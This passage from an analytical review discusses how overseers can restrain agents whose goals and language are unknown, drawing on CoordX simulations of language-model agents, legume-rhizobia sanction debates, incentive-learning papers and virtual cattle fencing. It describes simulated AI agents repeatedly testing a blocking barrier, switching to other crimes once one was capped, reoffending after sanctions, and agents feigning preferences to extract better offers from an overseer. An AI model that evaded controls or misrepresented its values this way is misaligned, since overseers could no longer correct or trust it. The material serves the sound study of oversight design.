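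Under strict blocking, the system refused every call to a crime tool. In the 18 runs that used CoordX this way, it refused 341 attempts and no crime took place. Signing and recording every action without enforcing anything made no clear difference. The researchers also tried budgets that allowed each crime a limited number of times, and no run exceeded its budget. Blocking did not solve the town's other problems. One strictly blocked world ended with only three of its ten agents alive because the others had run out of energy.

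For the sanction conditions, the researchers gave agents 80 points of Influence, a score that determined their pay for work, whenever they punched or intimidated someone. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In one condition, reports were proven at random, at rates taken from Australian police statistics, while in the other the signed record proved every report of a real crime. At first, agents had to walk to the police station to make a report, and few did. Over five runs, agents committed a total of 267 crimes with uncertain proof, 260 with the record and 191 with no enforcement.

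The third study was a fairer test, because agents could report from anywhere. They reported about one crime in three. With the record, 92 per cent of reports were proved, against 42 per cent without it, and there were fewer crimes in four of five pairs of runs. Yet sanctioned agents soon offended again, after a median of one game hour. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86 per cent of the crimes. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Blocking avoids this risk because it needs no reports.

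The sanctions may have failed simply because they were too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an offender lost 210 points for each proven report of intimidation. With a third of crimes reported and proof certain, the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the 80 gained from the crime. An agent that only compared payoffs would also have kept offending. The penalty would have outweighed the gain if victims and witnesses had reported at least 38 per cent of crimes (80/210), only slightly more than they did.

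Some evidence suggests that a larger penalty would not have stopped Anchor either. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, which its profile told it to seek. When the researchers removed the effects of Influence in the second study, crime did not clearly fall. Anchor could read every sanction, so the problem was not a lack of understanding. The other nine agents together committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 with the record, which suggests that more certain sanctions may influence agents without such a goal. But the prompts also told the agents that proof was certain, which may explain part of the drop.

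The zero under blocking is less surprising than it sounds, because the system refused the four crime tools and the agents had no way to attack it. The result shows that the barrier worked as designed against an agent that kept testing it, but an agent of unknown design might have other ways through. All the runs used one model, one agent committed most of the crimes, and each condition had only three to five runs. The authors also have an interest in the outcome, since two of them designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed its system of types. They disclosed this and published their code and data.

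Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite other simulations of language-model agents, with mixed results for sanctions. In Ng and Shen's marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator who guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions. In *Law in Silico*, however, agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. Sanctions can therefore work on some language models, but the CoordX studies give a reason to test how a particular agent responds before relying on them.

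### When the party that runs the barrier cheats

With blocking, the overseer has to trust whoever operates the barrier instead of the agent. The fourth CoordX study tested this by dividing the ten agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation, which included Anchor, hosted the town, checked every action and judged every report. In others, each organisation kept its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it.

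The researchers then scripted the host's organisation to cheat by letting its own agents' crimes through, deleting them from the log it held and filing false reports against agents of the other two organisations. The table gives totals over five runs for each condition.

| Who checked the actions | Crimes | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
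| A cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| All organisations, none cheating | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| All organisations, one cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints about real crimes. The victims' organisations kept reporting, and filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. No agent proposed to expel a member of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it.

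The two honest arrangements did equally well, and this is the comparison that matters for an overseer who runs both the site and the fence. A record that everyone checks is worth the trouble only when several parties depend on the barrier and cannot trust one another. If the record requires every other organisation to accept an action, any one of them can block a legitimate action. The study did not test this weakness, because the cheating organisation always applied the rules honestly to the others.

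### Replacement and selection

Suppose the site uses machines of several makes. The overseer replaces every machine it catches on the strip with a new one of a make that has a better record. After a few years crossings are rare, although no machine has changed its behaviour. Biologists call this selection. It works only if the makes differ in how often they cross and a new machine behaves much like others of its make.

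Ågren and colleagues give a formula that separates this from changing behaviour. Let zᵢ be how selfishly partner *i* behaves, and βᵢ how much that partner's behaviour matters to the enforcer. The selfishness that the enforcer experiences is

y = Σ βᵢ zᵢ.

The enforcer can lower *y* by changing how its partners behave (z) or by dealing less with the bad ones (β). If ten machines share the work equally and one crosses on every trip, *y* is 0.1. A successful sanction would reduce that machine's z from 1 to 0. Removing the machine reduces its β to 0, which has the same effect on *y* and doesn't require the machine to learn anything.

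The standard example in nature is legumes such as peas and soybeans, which share no language, goals or world model with their rhizobia, the bacteria that fix nitrogen for them. In 2003 Kiers and colleagues published an experiment on soybeans that tested what happens to rhizobia that stop cooperating. They made a normally cooperative strain "cheat" by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria almost no nitrogen to fix. They estimated that fixation fell to about 1 per cent of normal.

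The experimenters did this to whole plants, to one half of a divided root system and to single nodules. In each case the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. Within 48 hours the nodules in argon had become less permeable to oxygen, which suggests that the plant reduces the bacteria's oxygen supply. A shortage of nitrogen for the bacteria's own growth probably does not explain the difference by itself, since fixing nitrogen at even 1 per cent of the normal rate would have let them quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules.

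An effect of this size can change a population quickly. If cooperative bacteria leave twice as many descendants as cheats, the ratio of cooperators to cheats doubles each generation. Starting from 1 cooperator in 100, cooperators would be the majority after seven generations and more than 99 per cent after fourteen. Real populations would change more slowly, because many rhizobia live in the soil without infecting a plant, and a true cheat would gain something from the energy it saved.

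### Whether the plant is enforcing anything

Some researchers dispute that the soybeans were punishing cheats. In *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?* (2010), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues used the economic theory of employment contracts to compare two explanations. The first, host sanctions, is that hosts have evolved to punish cheats at some loss to themselves. The second, partner fidelity feedback, is that a healthy host automatically returns benefits to the partners that help it, so no punishment mechanism has to evolve. A plant then responds to a cheating partner as it would to any other setback, such as infertile soil, according to Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010). Weyl and colleagues found that punishment was unlikely to evolve from scratch in their model, and that published data on legumes fitted feedback better.

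Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) answered objections from Kiers and other biologists in *Reply to Kiers et al*. The disagreement was partly over words, because both sides accepted that plants distribute resources efficiently among partners and that this harms cheats as a side effect, but only one side called it a sanction. Weyl and colleagues argue that harm to cheats cannot settle the matter, because the sanction and feedback theories both predict it. The feedback theory also predicts that when the soil supplies enough nitrogen, a plant will shut down even nodules that work well. They add that the soybeans in the argon experiment might have been responding to the lack of nitrogen in the air rather than to the bacteria's failure to fix it.

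Ågren and colleagues later proposed reconciling the two views by counting an action as enforcement if it evolved at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour. Plants let unproductive roots wither, and probably did so before they had nodules, so cutting off useless bacteria may have begun as a by-product of that response. Once nodules existed, selection probably refined the response, which would make it enforcement by this definition. This argument is plausible, but it rests on likely history rather than a direct test.

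More recent findings are mixed. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* reports that a relative of alfalfa activates its defences against cheating bacteria, so the plant seems to do more than save resources. But *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* notes several reports that bacteria with mutations that stop them fixing nitrogen do not necessarily reproduce less. The halving in soybeans may therefore not hold for every legume or every kind of cheat.

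An overseer can cut off a machine's power whatever the plant's response evolved for, but the dispute is still relevant because an overseer could mistakenly select for performance instead of compliance. A plant that rewards productive nodules selects for productivity, which favours honest bacteria only while the plant needs their nitrogen. Likewise, an overseer who keeps the machines that deliver the most loads may end up with the ones that cross the strip, since the short cut makes them faster.

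Replacement also requires a better alternative. Underwood and Poole infected peas with a good strain and a weaker one in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The more nodules the weak strain occupied, the larger its nodules grew, until they were almost as large as those of the good strain. When they divided the roots between two pots and put one strain in each, the weak strain's nodules stayed small, so the plant must compare nodules across its whole root system. A plant with mostly weak partners would harm itself by starving them all. If every available make of machine crosses the strip, replacing one with another will not help, and the overseer has to block them instead.

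Selection can also work against the enforcer. Ågren and colleagues report that some lineages of honeybee workers lay eggs that escape the other workers' policing, and that these lineages can destroy whole colonies. A population of machines could have the same problem if the overseer removed only those it caught, because the machines best at avoiding detection would remain. The danger is greater when the agents change faster than the overseer's test. For example, a legume usually has one generation a year, while its bacteria can divide every few hours.

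### What these measures cost

Blocking also stops acts that do no harm. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from changing what an AI agent does. With CaMeL, an agent completed 77 per cent of benchmark tasks, compared with 84 per cent without a defence, and a stricter policy reduced this to 67 per cent. They did not measure this loss in their own town, where they removed only four tools, all chosen because they were crimes. The loss is likely to be larger when harmful and harmless acts look alike. For example, a fence around the strip also stops an unloaded machine that is too light to damage the cable. Yan and colleagues object more generally that blocking limits an agent's autonomy, which matters to an overseer when the agent's judgement is sometimes better than the rule.

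A blocked agent may find another route. In one CoordX run with crime budgets, the agents used up the allowance for intimidation, the mildest of the four crimes, and then turned to punching. Agents could also insult or mislead one another with permitted tools, but the researchers did not measure whether they did so more often. On the site, a machine that cannot cross the strip may push its loads across, or drive along the edge until the ground gives way. The overseer can block each new route, but it learns of most routes only after the agent has used them.

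Blocking can also deprive the overseer of information. If the agent can see a fence from a distance, it may never approach, and the overseer won't find out whether it would still cross. A barrier that records failed attempts reveals more. The CoordX system refused 75 attempts in one run and 3 in another under the same rules, which showed the researchers how often the barrier was tested. But a refused attempt doesn't reveal what the agent would do if it could succeed and then faced a penalty.

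Success can also make a barrier look unnecessary. Ågren and colleagues observe that the most effective enforcement is often the hardest to see, and that the best evidence for it comes from experiments that imitate rebellion. They illustrate the danger with a model of the bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria and harms those that stay dark. More enforcement benefits the squid only while

d × z > C,

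where *z* is the average darkness of its bacteria, *d* the risk that a wholly dark squid gets eaten and *C* the cost of enforcing. With the illustrative values d = 0.75 and C = 0.05, the benefit disappears once z falls below about 0.07. Enforcement can then decline until dark bacteria return. An overseer who removes a fence because nobody has crossed it for a year may start the same cycle. Opening the fence briefly, at a time when the cable carries no current, would be a safer way to find out whether it is still necessary.

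The overseer loses the most with exclusion, because it gives up everything useful that the agent did. A pea plant that starved all its weak nodules would lose the nitrogen they supply, and a site that dismisses its only carrier must move its loads another way. Removing power for part of the day, or banning the agent from one area, preserves more of its value. How much the overseer loses by replacing the agent depends on whether it can get a substitute and how much it knows about the substitute's behaviour. A familiar machine that crosses once a month may be preferable to an unfamiliar one.

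### Choosing between blocking and sanctions

Hyland-Wood and colleagues recommend blocking for acts that must never happen, and sanctions backed by a reliable record for acts that nobody can refuse in advance. That leaves a large middle group, in which the overseer could block the act but a violation would not be a disaster. For these it can compare costs. Let *H* be the harm from one violation, *n* the number of violations it expects over some period if it relies on sanctions, *S* the cost of running the sanctions and *B* the cost of blocking, including the useful acts that the barrier prevents. Blocking is the better choice when

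n × H + S > B.

Suppose each crossing does $500 of damage on average, sanctions cost $500 a year to run, and a fence costs $3,000 a year, including the cost of longer trips. Sanctions are then cheaper only if the agent crosses fewer than five times a year. The overseer may be able to estimate the number of crossings for a familiar kind of agent but not for an unfamiliar one, and an agent like Anchor may never stop crossing. The overseer should therefore block first if it controls the point of access, has a test that always gives an answer, and would suffer real harm from a violation. It should switch to sanctions only when it has evidence that violations will be rare enough to make them cheaper.

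The overseer can gather that evidence where violations are harmless. For example, it could mark a second strip with no cable under it, leave it unfenced and penalise each crossing. If the agent soon stops crossing, the overseer has some reason to try penalties at the real strip, though the short cut there may be worth more or less to the agent. If the agent keeps crossing, the real strip should stay fenced while the overseer tests other penalties. When a single violation would be catastrophic or irreversible, even a successful trial is not enough reason to rely on penalties, because an agent that has learned from them can still make a mistake.

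The overseer cannot block some acts, such as returning a load late. For these, it has to use sanctions from the start and keep exclusion in reserve. It can set a limit in advance, such as ten late loads without improvement, after which it withdraws the work or brings in another machine. This limits the damage even if the agent never responds to penalties.

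## Finding out what the agent values by changing its payoffs

A penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the rule, and an overseer that shares no language with the agent has to estimate both amounts from the agent's behavior. The overseer learns much more if it changes the payoffs of the agent's options and observes how the agent's choices respond. Computer scientists have proved that this can work even if the overseer initially knows nothing about the agent's goals, as long as the agent learns from experience and the overseer can supply something the agent values.

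### Why watching is not enough

Suppose crossing the strip is worth 0.7 to the agent and going round it is worth 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overseer does not know these numbers. If nobody interferes, the agent crosses every time. After 1,000 crossings, the overseer knows which route the agent prefers but not by how much, because the agent would also have crossed every time if going round were worth 0.69 or 0.

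*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common weakness of methods that infer preferences from a fixed record of behaviour. Many of those methods also assume that agents have reached an equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own behaviour. This is a strong assumption about unfamiliar agents, since equilibria can be very hard to find even for someone who knows all the payoffs. In the paper's model, the overseer instead pays agents for particular actions and can change the payments every round.

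Even with payments, the overseer can learn only the differences between the values an agent places on its options. An agent that values crossing at 0.9 and going round at 0.6 would respond to every payment in the same way as one that values them at 0.7 and 0.4. Payments also can't reveal some effects that agents have on each other. For example, if a second machine's noise bothers the first one equally on both routes, no payment for choosing a route will reveal this. The difference in value between the routes is usually enough for enforcement, because a payment or penalty has to outweigh it. But the overseer can't tell from it whether the agent would rather leave the site altogether, unless leaving is one of the agent's options.

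### Why searching for the switching price can fail

The obvious method is to raise the payment for going round until the agent switches. This works if the agent already knows what each route is worth to it and responds only to the current offer. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) study such an agent in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*. Each choice narrows the range for how much more the agent values crossing than going round. If it crosses when the overseer offers 0.2 for going round, the difference is at least 0.2, and if it goes round for 0.35, the difference is at most 0.35. Their overseer sometimes makes random offers, which rule out wrong estimates, and otherwise pays the estimated difference plus a margin for error. Over T rounds, its total loss compared with an overseer who knew everything from the start grows roughly as √T, so the loss per round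 shrinks towards zero. One of their examples is a clinic that pays patients to take their medicine and can see whether they do, but not how much they dislike it. That example involves unknown goals, but not the lack of a shared language or world model.

An agent that learns from experience also responds to past payments. Zhang and colleagues assume only that their agents are no-regret learners, which in the long run do on average at least as well as their best single fixed action would have done. Let r_t(a) be the reward, including any payment, that action *a* would have brought on trip *t*, and let a_t be the action that the agent took. Its regret after T trips is

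R(T) = max over a of Σ [r_t(a) − r_t(a_t)]

and Zhang and colleagues assume that this never exceeds C√T, where C is a constant. Regret per trip therefore shrinks towards zero, but individual choices can be poor for a long time.

One common no-regret algorithm, multiplicative weights, adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the action with the higher total. Suppose such an agent makes 1,000 trips without payments, and crossing earns 0.3 more per trip than going round. Crossing is then ahead by 300. If the overseer now offers 0.4 for going round, that route earns 0.1 more per trip than crossing and takes 3,000 trips to catch up. After 500 of these trips, with the usual settings for a run of 4,000, the agent would still cross about 96 per cent of the time. An overseer who stopped there would conclude that crossing was worth over 0.4 more to the agent than going round, when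 the difference is 0.3.

An agent can also do better than either fixed route, for example by switching at the right moments as payments change. Zhang and colleagues point out that once it is ahead of every fixed action by an amount K, it can do anything for the next K rounds and still count as a no-regret learner. It could, for example, ignore a good offer for all of those rounds.

### Payments that cancel the agent's preferences

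In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the overseer sets payments as if it wanted the agent to earn as little as possible. Payments must lie between 0 and 2 and average 1 across the actions, so the overseer can pay less for one route only by paying more for the other. The agent tries to maximize its own value plus the payment and the overseer tries to minimize the same total, so this is a zero-sum game.

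Since only differences matter, the average value of 0.55 can be subtracted from both routes, which leaves u = 0.15 for crossing and u = −0.15 for going round. At equilibrium the payments are

p = 1 − u,

or 0.85 for crossing and 1.15 for going round. Both routes then give the agent a total of exactly 1. With any other payments, one route would give more than 1, the agent would take it, and the overseer would do better to cut the payment for that route. The equilibrium payments therefore mirror the agent's values, and the difference between them is the 0.3 that the overseer wanted to know.

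The overseer cannot calculate these payments in advance, because it does not know *u*, but it can approach them by reacting to the agent's choices. It starts by paying 1 for either route. After each trip it lowers the payment for the route that the agent took by a small step η, and then raises both payments equally to bring the average back to 1. In symbols,

p_{t+1} = Π[p_t − η x_t],

where x_t records the agent's choice and Π picks the nearest permitted payments. At the end the overseer averages all the payments it has set.

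For 5,000 trips and two routes, Zhang and colleagues recommend a step of √(2/5,000) = 0.02. The first crossing changes the payments to 0.99 and 1.01. After fifteen crossings in a row they reach 0.85 and 1.15, and the agent has no reason to prefer either route. A real learner would probably react late, keep crossing and push the difference past 0.3, then go round too often and push it back. Averaging evens out these swings, so the overseer never has to identify when the agent switched. Because the overseer keeps cutting the payment for whatever the agent does most, the agent's average total cannot stay much above 1, so it cannot build up a lead that would let it ignore later offers.

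With *m* actions, the method estimates every value to within ε in a number of rounds proportional to

(m³ + C²m²) / ε².

Estimating the agent's values ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many rounds. No method can avoid the division by ε², because an agent that acts on slightly wrong values looks exactly like one that has the right values but learns a little more slowly. Zhang and colleagues show that any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, which is 625 when C is 1 and ε is 0.02. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) does reduce the dependence on *m* from m³ to m for a single agent, so going from two actions to twenty multiplies the number of rounds by ten rather than by up to a thousand.

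The agent keeps crossing while the overseer is learning, and near equilibrium it has no reason to stop. The overseer should therefore run the procedure on the trial strip, which has no cable under it.

### Changing the choice

Suppose the overseer has estimated each value to within 0.02. The estimated difference of 0.3 could then be wrong by up to 0.04, so the overseer offers a reward of 0.35 for going round, slightly more than the largest possible difference. Going round is now worth 0.75 and crossing 0.7.

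The agent will not stop crossing immediately. Each crossing leaves it 0.05 worse off, and if C is 1 its regret over 10,000 trips can reach 100, so it could cross up to 2,000 times. Over a million trips the limit is 20,000 crossings, or 2 per cent. A payment of 0.5 would leave the agent 0.2 worse off per crossing and reduce the limit to 0.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues call this use of payments steering. Their overseer first learns the agents' values, then works out which behaviour is best for itself after payments. Over T rounds, its average result falls short of that best outcome by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving the shortfall can take sixteen times as many rounds. They also prove that with some no-regret learners, no overseer can do better than that outcome in the long run, even if it knows the learners' values from the start.

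Paying 0.35 on every trip is expensive, but the overseer can produce the same difference by withholding something the agent already receives. Suppose the site gives the machine free power worth 0.5 per trip. If the overseer withholds 0.35 of it after each crossing, crossing is worth 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 and going round is worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Going round is again worth 0.05 more, and the overseer spends nothing extra. The learning procedure works similarly. It starts with a payment of 1 for every action and moves part of that payment from one route to the other.

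Withdrawing a benefit has limits that adding one does not. The overseer cannot withhold more than it supplies, so withdrawing a benefit worth 0.2 could not outweigh a difference of 0.3. Withdrawal also works only if the agent cannot replace the benefit from elsewhere. The calculation assumes that losing 0.35 matters as much to the agent as failing to gain 0.35, which may not be true of every agent.

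### Several agents and the use of signals

If two machines work on the site, the value of crossing for one machine may depend on where the other is, for example because they get in each other's way. The overseer then has to learn each machine's values for every combination of the others' actions. Ten machines with two routes each have 1,024 combinations of routes.

Zhang and colleagues handle this by studying one agent at a time. The overseer sends every other agent a signal that stands for an action, and pays the agent 2 for taking it. No action is worth more than 1 without this payment, so the other agents soon learn to follow their signals nearly all the time. The overseer also sends a signal to the agent under study, and learns that agent's values with the single-agent method.

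The signals also keep an agent's past from interfering. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents have no regret for each signal separately, as they would if they kept a separate record for each one. Without signals, an agent could do much better than any fixed action would have done while the overseer was studying other agents, and then behave unpredictably when the overseer studied it. The search for a switching price also works if the overseer uses a new signal each time it changes the payment, because the agent then starts a new record and old payments no longer matter. Yorulmaz and Başar build on this in algorithms that repeatedly narrow the range of possible values, and extend them to games with several stages in which the overseer sees only what actually happened.

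These signals can work without a shared language. A coloured lamp is enough, because the agent learns from the payoffs what to do under each colour. But the agent must be able to tell the colours apart and treat them as separate situations. An agent that cannot see colour, or that treats the lamp as irrelevant, would combine its records from different colours.

### What the overseer has to assume

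Zhang and colleagues prove their results for idealised agents. The overseer in their model knows nothing about the agents' goals and does not need to explain anything, because the agents do not see the payments before they choose. But the proofs rest on assumptions that an agent of unknown design may not satisfy.

The procedure requires the agent's values to lie within a known range, but an overseer that doesn't know the agent's goals doesn't know this range either. Suppose that crossing were worth 5 to the agent and going round 0.4. The procedure allows a difference in payments of at most 2, which could not cancel the difference of 4.6. The payment for crossing would fall to 0 and stay there while the agent went on crossing. The overseer could then tell that the agent cared more about crossing than the range allowed for, and could raise the range if it had enough to offer.

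The list of actions is a harder problem, because it depends on the overseer's world model. The overseer sorts trips into "crossing" and "going round", but the agent may also distinguish dry ground from wet. Suppose crossing is worth 0.9 to it when the ground is dry and 0.5 when it is wet, while going round is always worth 0.4. If half the days are wet, crossing is worth 0.7 on average, as before. But any difference in payments between 0.1 and 0.5 now leads the agent to cross on dry days and go round on wet ones. It then uses each route half the time, which leaves the payments roughly where they are, so the procedure can settle anywhere in that range, not necessarily near 0.3. The overseer can check for this by adding a little to the learned difference. An agent with a single value for crossing should then nearly stop crossing, whereas this one would still cross on every dry day. The overseer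 would then know that it was missing a distinction, though not which one.

Some actions, such as how fast to drive or how much to carry, vary by degree and do not form a list. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) covers these by estimating how agents' costs change as they do slightly more or less of something. However, it infers this from the equilibrium the agents reach under each set of incentives, so it assumes that they reach one, an assumption Zhang and colleagues avoid.

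The no-regret assumption requires the agent to learn from consequences, though not to know its own values at the start. A machine that runs a fixed program will never respond to payments. Neither will one that doesn't connect them with the route it took, perhaps because its world model treats power as something its actions don't affect. The agent's values must also stay the same throughout. If its goals changed over 5,000 trips, the overseer would get an average of its old and new preferences.

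Finally, the method is partly circular, because the overseer must already know one thing the agent wants, to use as a reward, before it can measure what else the agent values. It can express those other values only in units of that reward. The overseer can look for a suitable reward by trial, giving power for going round for a while, then access to shade, then repairs, and watching whether any of them changes the agent's route. A reward that works may later stop working, since extra power is worth nothing to a machine with a full battery. A supposed penalty may also turn out to be a reward, as being reported was for Anchor in CoordX World.

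If no payment of any kind changes the agent's behaviour, the overseer has to fall back on blocking, exclusion or replacement.

### Agents that are still learning or that pretend

An agent may not yet know what it prefers. A new machine that has never taken the long way round can only guess how long it takes, and its early choices reflect that guess. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies an overseer who never sees the agent's rewards while the agent is still discovering them. It shows that the overseer's estimates become reliable only after the agent has started to choose correctly most of the time. With this delay, the paper's bound on the overseer's total loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^(11/12), compared with √T for an agent that knows its own values. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 316,000 against 1,000. These are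 upper limits, and a better method might lose less.

An agent might also act as if it had different values to get better offers. Suppose the carrier would go round for anything over 0.3 but keeps crossing until the overseer offers 0.65. Each time it turns down 0.35, it gives up 0.05. Once the overseer offers 0.65, the carrier gains an extra 0.3 per trip, so it recovers the loss from a hundred refusals within 17 trips. Dogan and colleagues conclude that an overseer who sees only the agent's choices cannot prevent this. The no-regret assumption in the proofs of Zhang and colleagues does limit it, because an agent that turned down good offers indefinitely would build up too much regret. But this also means the proofs do not apply to an agent patient enough to accept large losses now for larger gains later.

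Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, offer a partial remedy for agents that look ahead but care less about the future than the present. The overseer waits before it uses what it has learned. If the agent's choice today cannot affect its payments for the next ℓ rounds, the most it can expect to gain by giving up something today is

2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ),

where B is the largest reward possible in one round and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, a delay of 73 rounds brings this below 0.01, so the agent has almost no reason to pretend. With γ = 0.99 the delay has to be 986 rounds, and an agent that cared equally about every future round would not be affected at all.

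Most of their method depends on a shared language. The overseer announces how it will respond to each report the agent could make, and the agent reports its private situation, truthfully or not. Without a shared language, the overseer doesn't get these reports, but it can still use the delay, for example by leaving the payments unchanged for 73 trips after each observation. But it would have to guess γ, and a wrong guess would leave it open to manipulation.

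### Promises that cost little or nothing

When several agents affect one another, the overseer can sometimes change their behaviour by promising payments it never has to make. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) describes two agents that each choose between a fast service and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast service earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If both choose fast they earn 3 each, and if both choose slow they earn 2 each. The overseer wants them to choose different services, so it promises the first agent 10 if both choose fast, and the second agent 10 if both choose slow. The first agent now earns more on the fast service whatever the second does, and the second earns more on the slow service whatever the first does, so they choose different services and the overseer pays nothing.

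Monderer and Tennenholtz call an outcome k-implementable if the overseer can bring it about with promises that cost it at most *k*. For a particular combination of actions *z*, the lowest possible price is

k(z) = Σ_i max over x of [U_i(x, z_−i) − U_i(z)],

where U_i is agent *i*'s payoff and z_−i stands for what the others do in *z*. The price is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone, so it is zero exactly when *z* is already an equilibrium. A single carrier gains 0.3 by crossing, and no promise can make it go round for less.

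With two carriers, the overseer may be able to change what both do by promising a reward it never has to give. Suppose crossing is always worth 0.7 to a carrier, while going round is worth 0.4 if it goes alone and 0.8 if both go, because together they keep the path firm. Both may keep crossing, since neither gains by going round alone. If the overseer promises an extra 0.35 to any carrier that goes round alone, doing so is worth 0.75, and going round is better whatever the other carrier does. Once both go round, neither is alone, so the overseer owes nothing.

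This depends on conditions that the three gaps remove. The overseer in Monderer and Tennenholtz knows the agents' payoffs and can see what they do, and the agents know about its promises and believe them. If the carriers share no language with the overseer, they discover the promise only when one of them goes round alone and receives the 0.35, so the overseer has to pay for a while before the payments become unnecessary. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) works out how much an overseer must pay when it knows the agents' payoffs and the agents learn from experience. No fixed total budget is enough for every number of rounds, but if the target is an equilibrium, the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. Yorulmaz and Başar later achieved this for an overseer that doesn't know the payoffs, although the average payment over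 T rounds falls only in proportion to about 1/T^(1/8). Leaving aside constants and logarithms, it takes a hundred million rounds to fall to a tenth of its starting level.

Other targets need permanent payments. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) describes a game in which signals and shrinking payments together cannot keep the players at the overseer's target, so the average payment has to stay above zero. Similarly, the lone carrier will always gain 0.3 by crossing, so the overseer has to keep outweighing that gain, either by paying for the detour or by staying ready to withdraw power after a crossing.

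## Designing a penalty the agent can learn from

Once the overseer has estimated how much the agent gains by crossing, it can calculate how large the penalty must be. As in the earlier calculation for the strip and the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, the probability of a penalty times its size must exceed the gain, or p × s > g. If crossing saves the agent 4 units of battery charge and the overseer detects one crossing in four, the penalty must exceed 4/0.25 = 16 units. If the overseer detects only one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 80 units.

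In the formula, the chance of detection and the size of the penalty are interchangeable. A penalty of 20 with a detection chance of 0.25 averages 5 units per crossing, and so does a penalty of 100 with a chance of 0.05. Sensors and patrols cost money, while a larger penalty may cost the overseer nothing extra, so rare, heavy penalties look cheapest. They may work on an agent that knows the odds, but an agent that nobody has told about the rule can learn the odds only by getting caught.

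### Why certainty matters more than size

The chance of n unpunished crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten crossings this is about 6 per cent when p is 0.25 and about 60 per cent when p is 0.05. When p is 0.05, the agent will probably cross ten times, gain 40 units and have no evidence that there is a rule. A penalty ten times as large would make no difference, because the agent has not experienced it yet.

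Rare, heavy penalties also make learning depend on luck. Suppose the agent judges crossing by its average result so far. If it is penalized 100 units on its first crossing, it would need 24 unpunished crossings to break even, so it will probably never try again. Another agent under the same rule may cross for weeks before being penalized. If every crossing instead brings a penalty of 5, every agent ends up 1 unit worse off each time it crosses, starting with the first.

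Certainty also helps the agent work out what the penalty is for. Suppose it loses power while crossing the strip in the rain and cannot tell whether the rain or the strip was responsible. If a penalty follows every crossing, one dry crossing is enough to find out, but if a penalty follows only one crossing in twenty, the agent will need twenty dry crossings on average before a second loss rules out the rain.

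Delay makes this problem worse. In ten minutes the carrier may brake, unload and pass several people, and any of these could seem to have caused the loss. A late penalty also has less effect if the agent cares less about the future than the present. If it discounts each minute by 10 per cent, a loss ten minutes away has about 35 per cent of its full weight, and even a penalty that is certain to follow would have to exceed 11.5 units instead of 4.

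The overseer must also avoid penalising the agent when it obeys. Let q be the chance that a faulty sensor triggers the penalty on a trip round the strip. Staying off then reduces the agent's risk only from p to q, so the condition becomes

(p − q) × s > g.

With p at 0.25 and q at 0.1, the penalty must exceed about 27 units instead of 16. If q equals p, no penalty will work, however large.

Rare penalties do have one advantage, which is that an agent takes longer to detect that they have stopped. An agent used to losing power on every crossing can discover this in a single attempt, whereas one used to a 5 per cent risk would need 59 unpunished crossings before the probability of such a run by luck fell below 5 per cent. The overseer could therefore penalise every crossing at first and do so less often once the agent has learned.

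### How a virtual fence works

Virtual fencing keeps cattle inside an area without a physical barrier, and its penalties are close to certain and almost immediate. The farmer and the cow share no language and have different goals, since the farmer may want to save grass for tomorrow that the cow wants to eat today. Their world models overlap more, since both can perceive grass, ditches and sounds, but the boundary exists only as coordinates in the farmer's software.

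*Stress indicators in dairy cows adapting to virtual fencing* (Fuchs, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a collar with a satellite receiver, made by the Norwegian company Nofence. It records the cow's position once a second when she is within 30 metres of the boundary, and four times a second within 3.5 metres. At the boundary it plays a tone for 5 to 20 seconds, depending on her speed. It gives her neck an electric pulse of 0.2 joules only if she keeps going instead of turning back. An ordinary electric fence can deliver up to 5 joules, though in a much shorter burst.

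The collar also has to let the animal end the penalty. *Virtual Fence Responses Are Socially Facilitated in Beef Cattle* (Keshavarzi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that in eShepherd, an Australian system, the tones and pulses stop as soon as the animal turns back. Suppose the strip is 20 metres wide and the agent loses 1 unit for every metre it travels there in either direction. Once it has gone 12 metres, it would lose 12 more units by turning back but only 8 by going on, so the penalty would encourage it to cross. If the losses stop when it turns back, it can retreat from any point without losing more.

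A cow that grazes her way across the line pauses often, and each pause looks like a correct response to the tone. The eShepherd collar therefore gives her a pulse after three consecutive tones if she gradually moves across without turning round.

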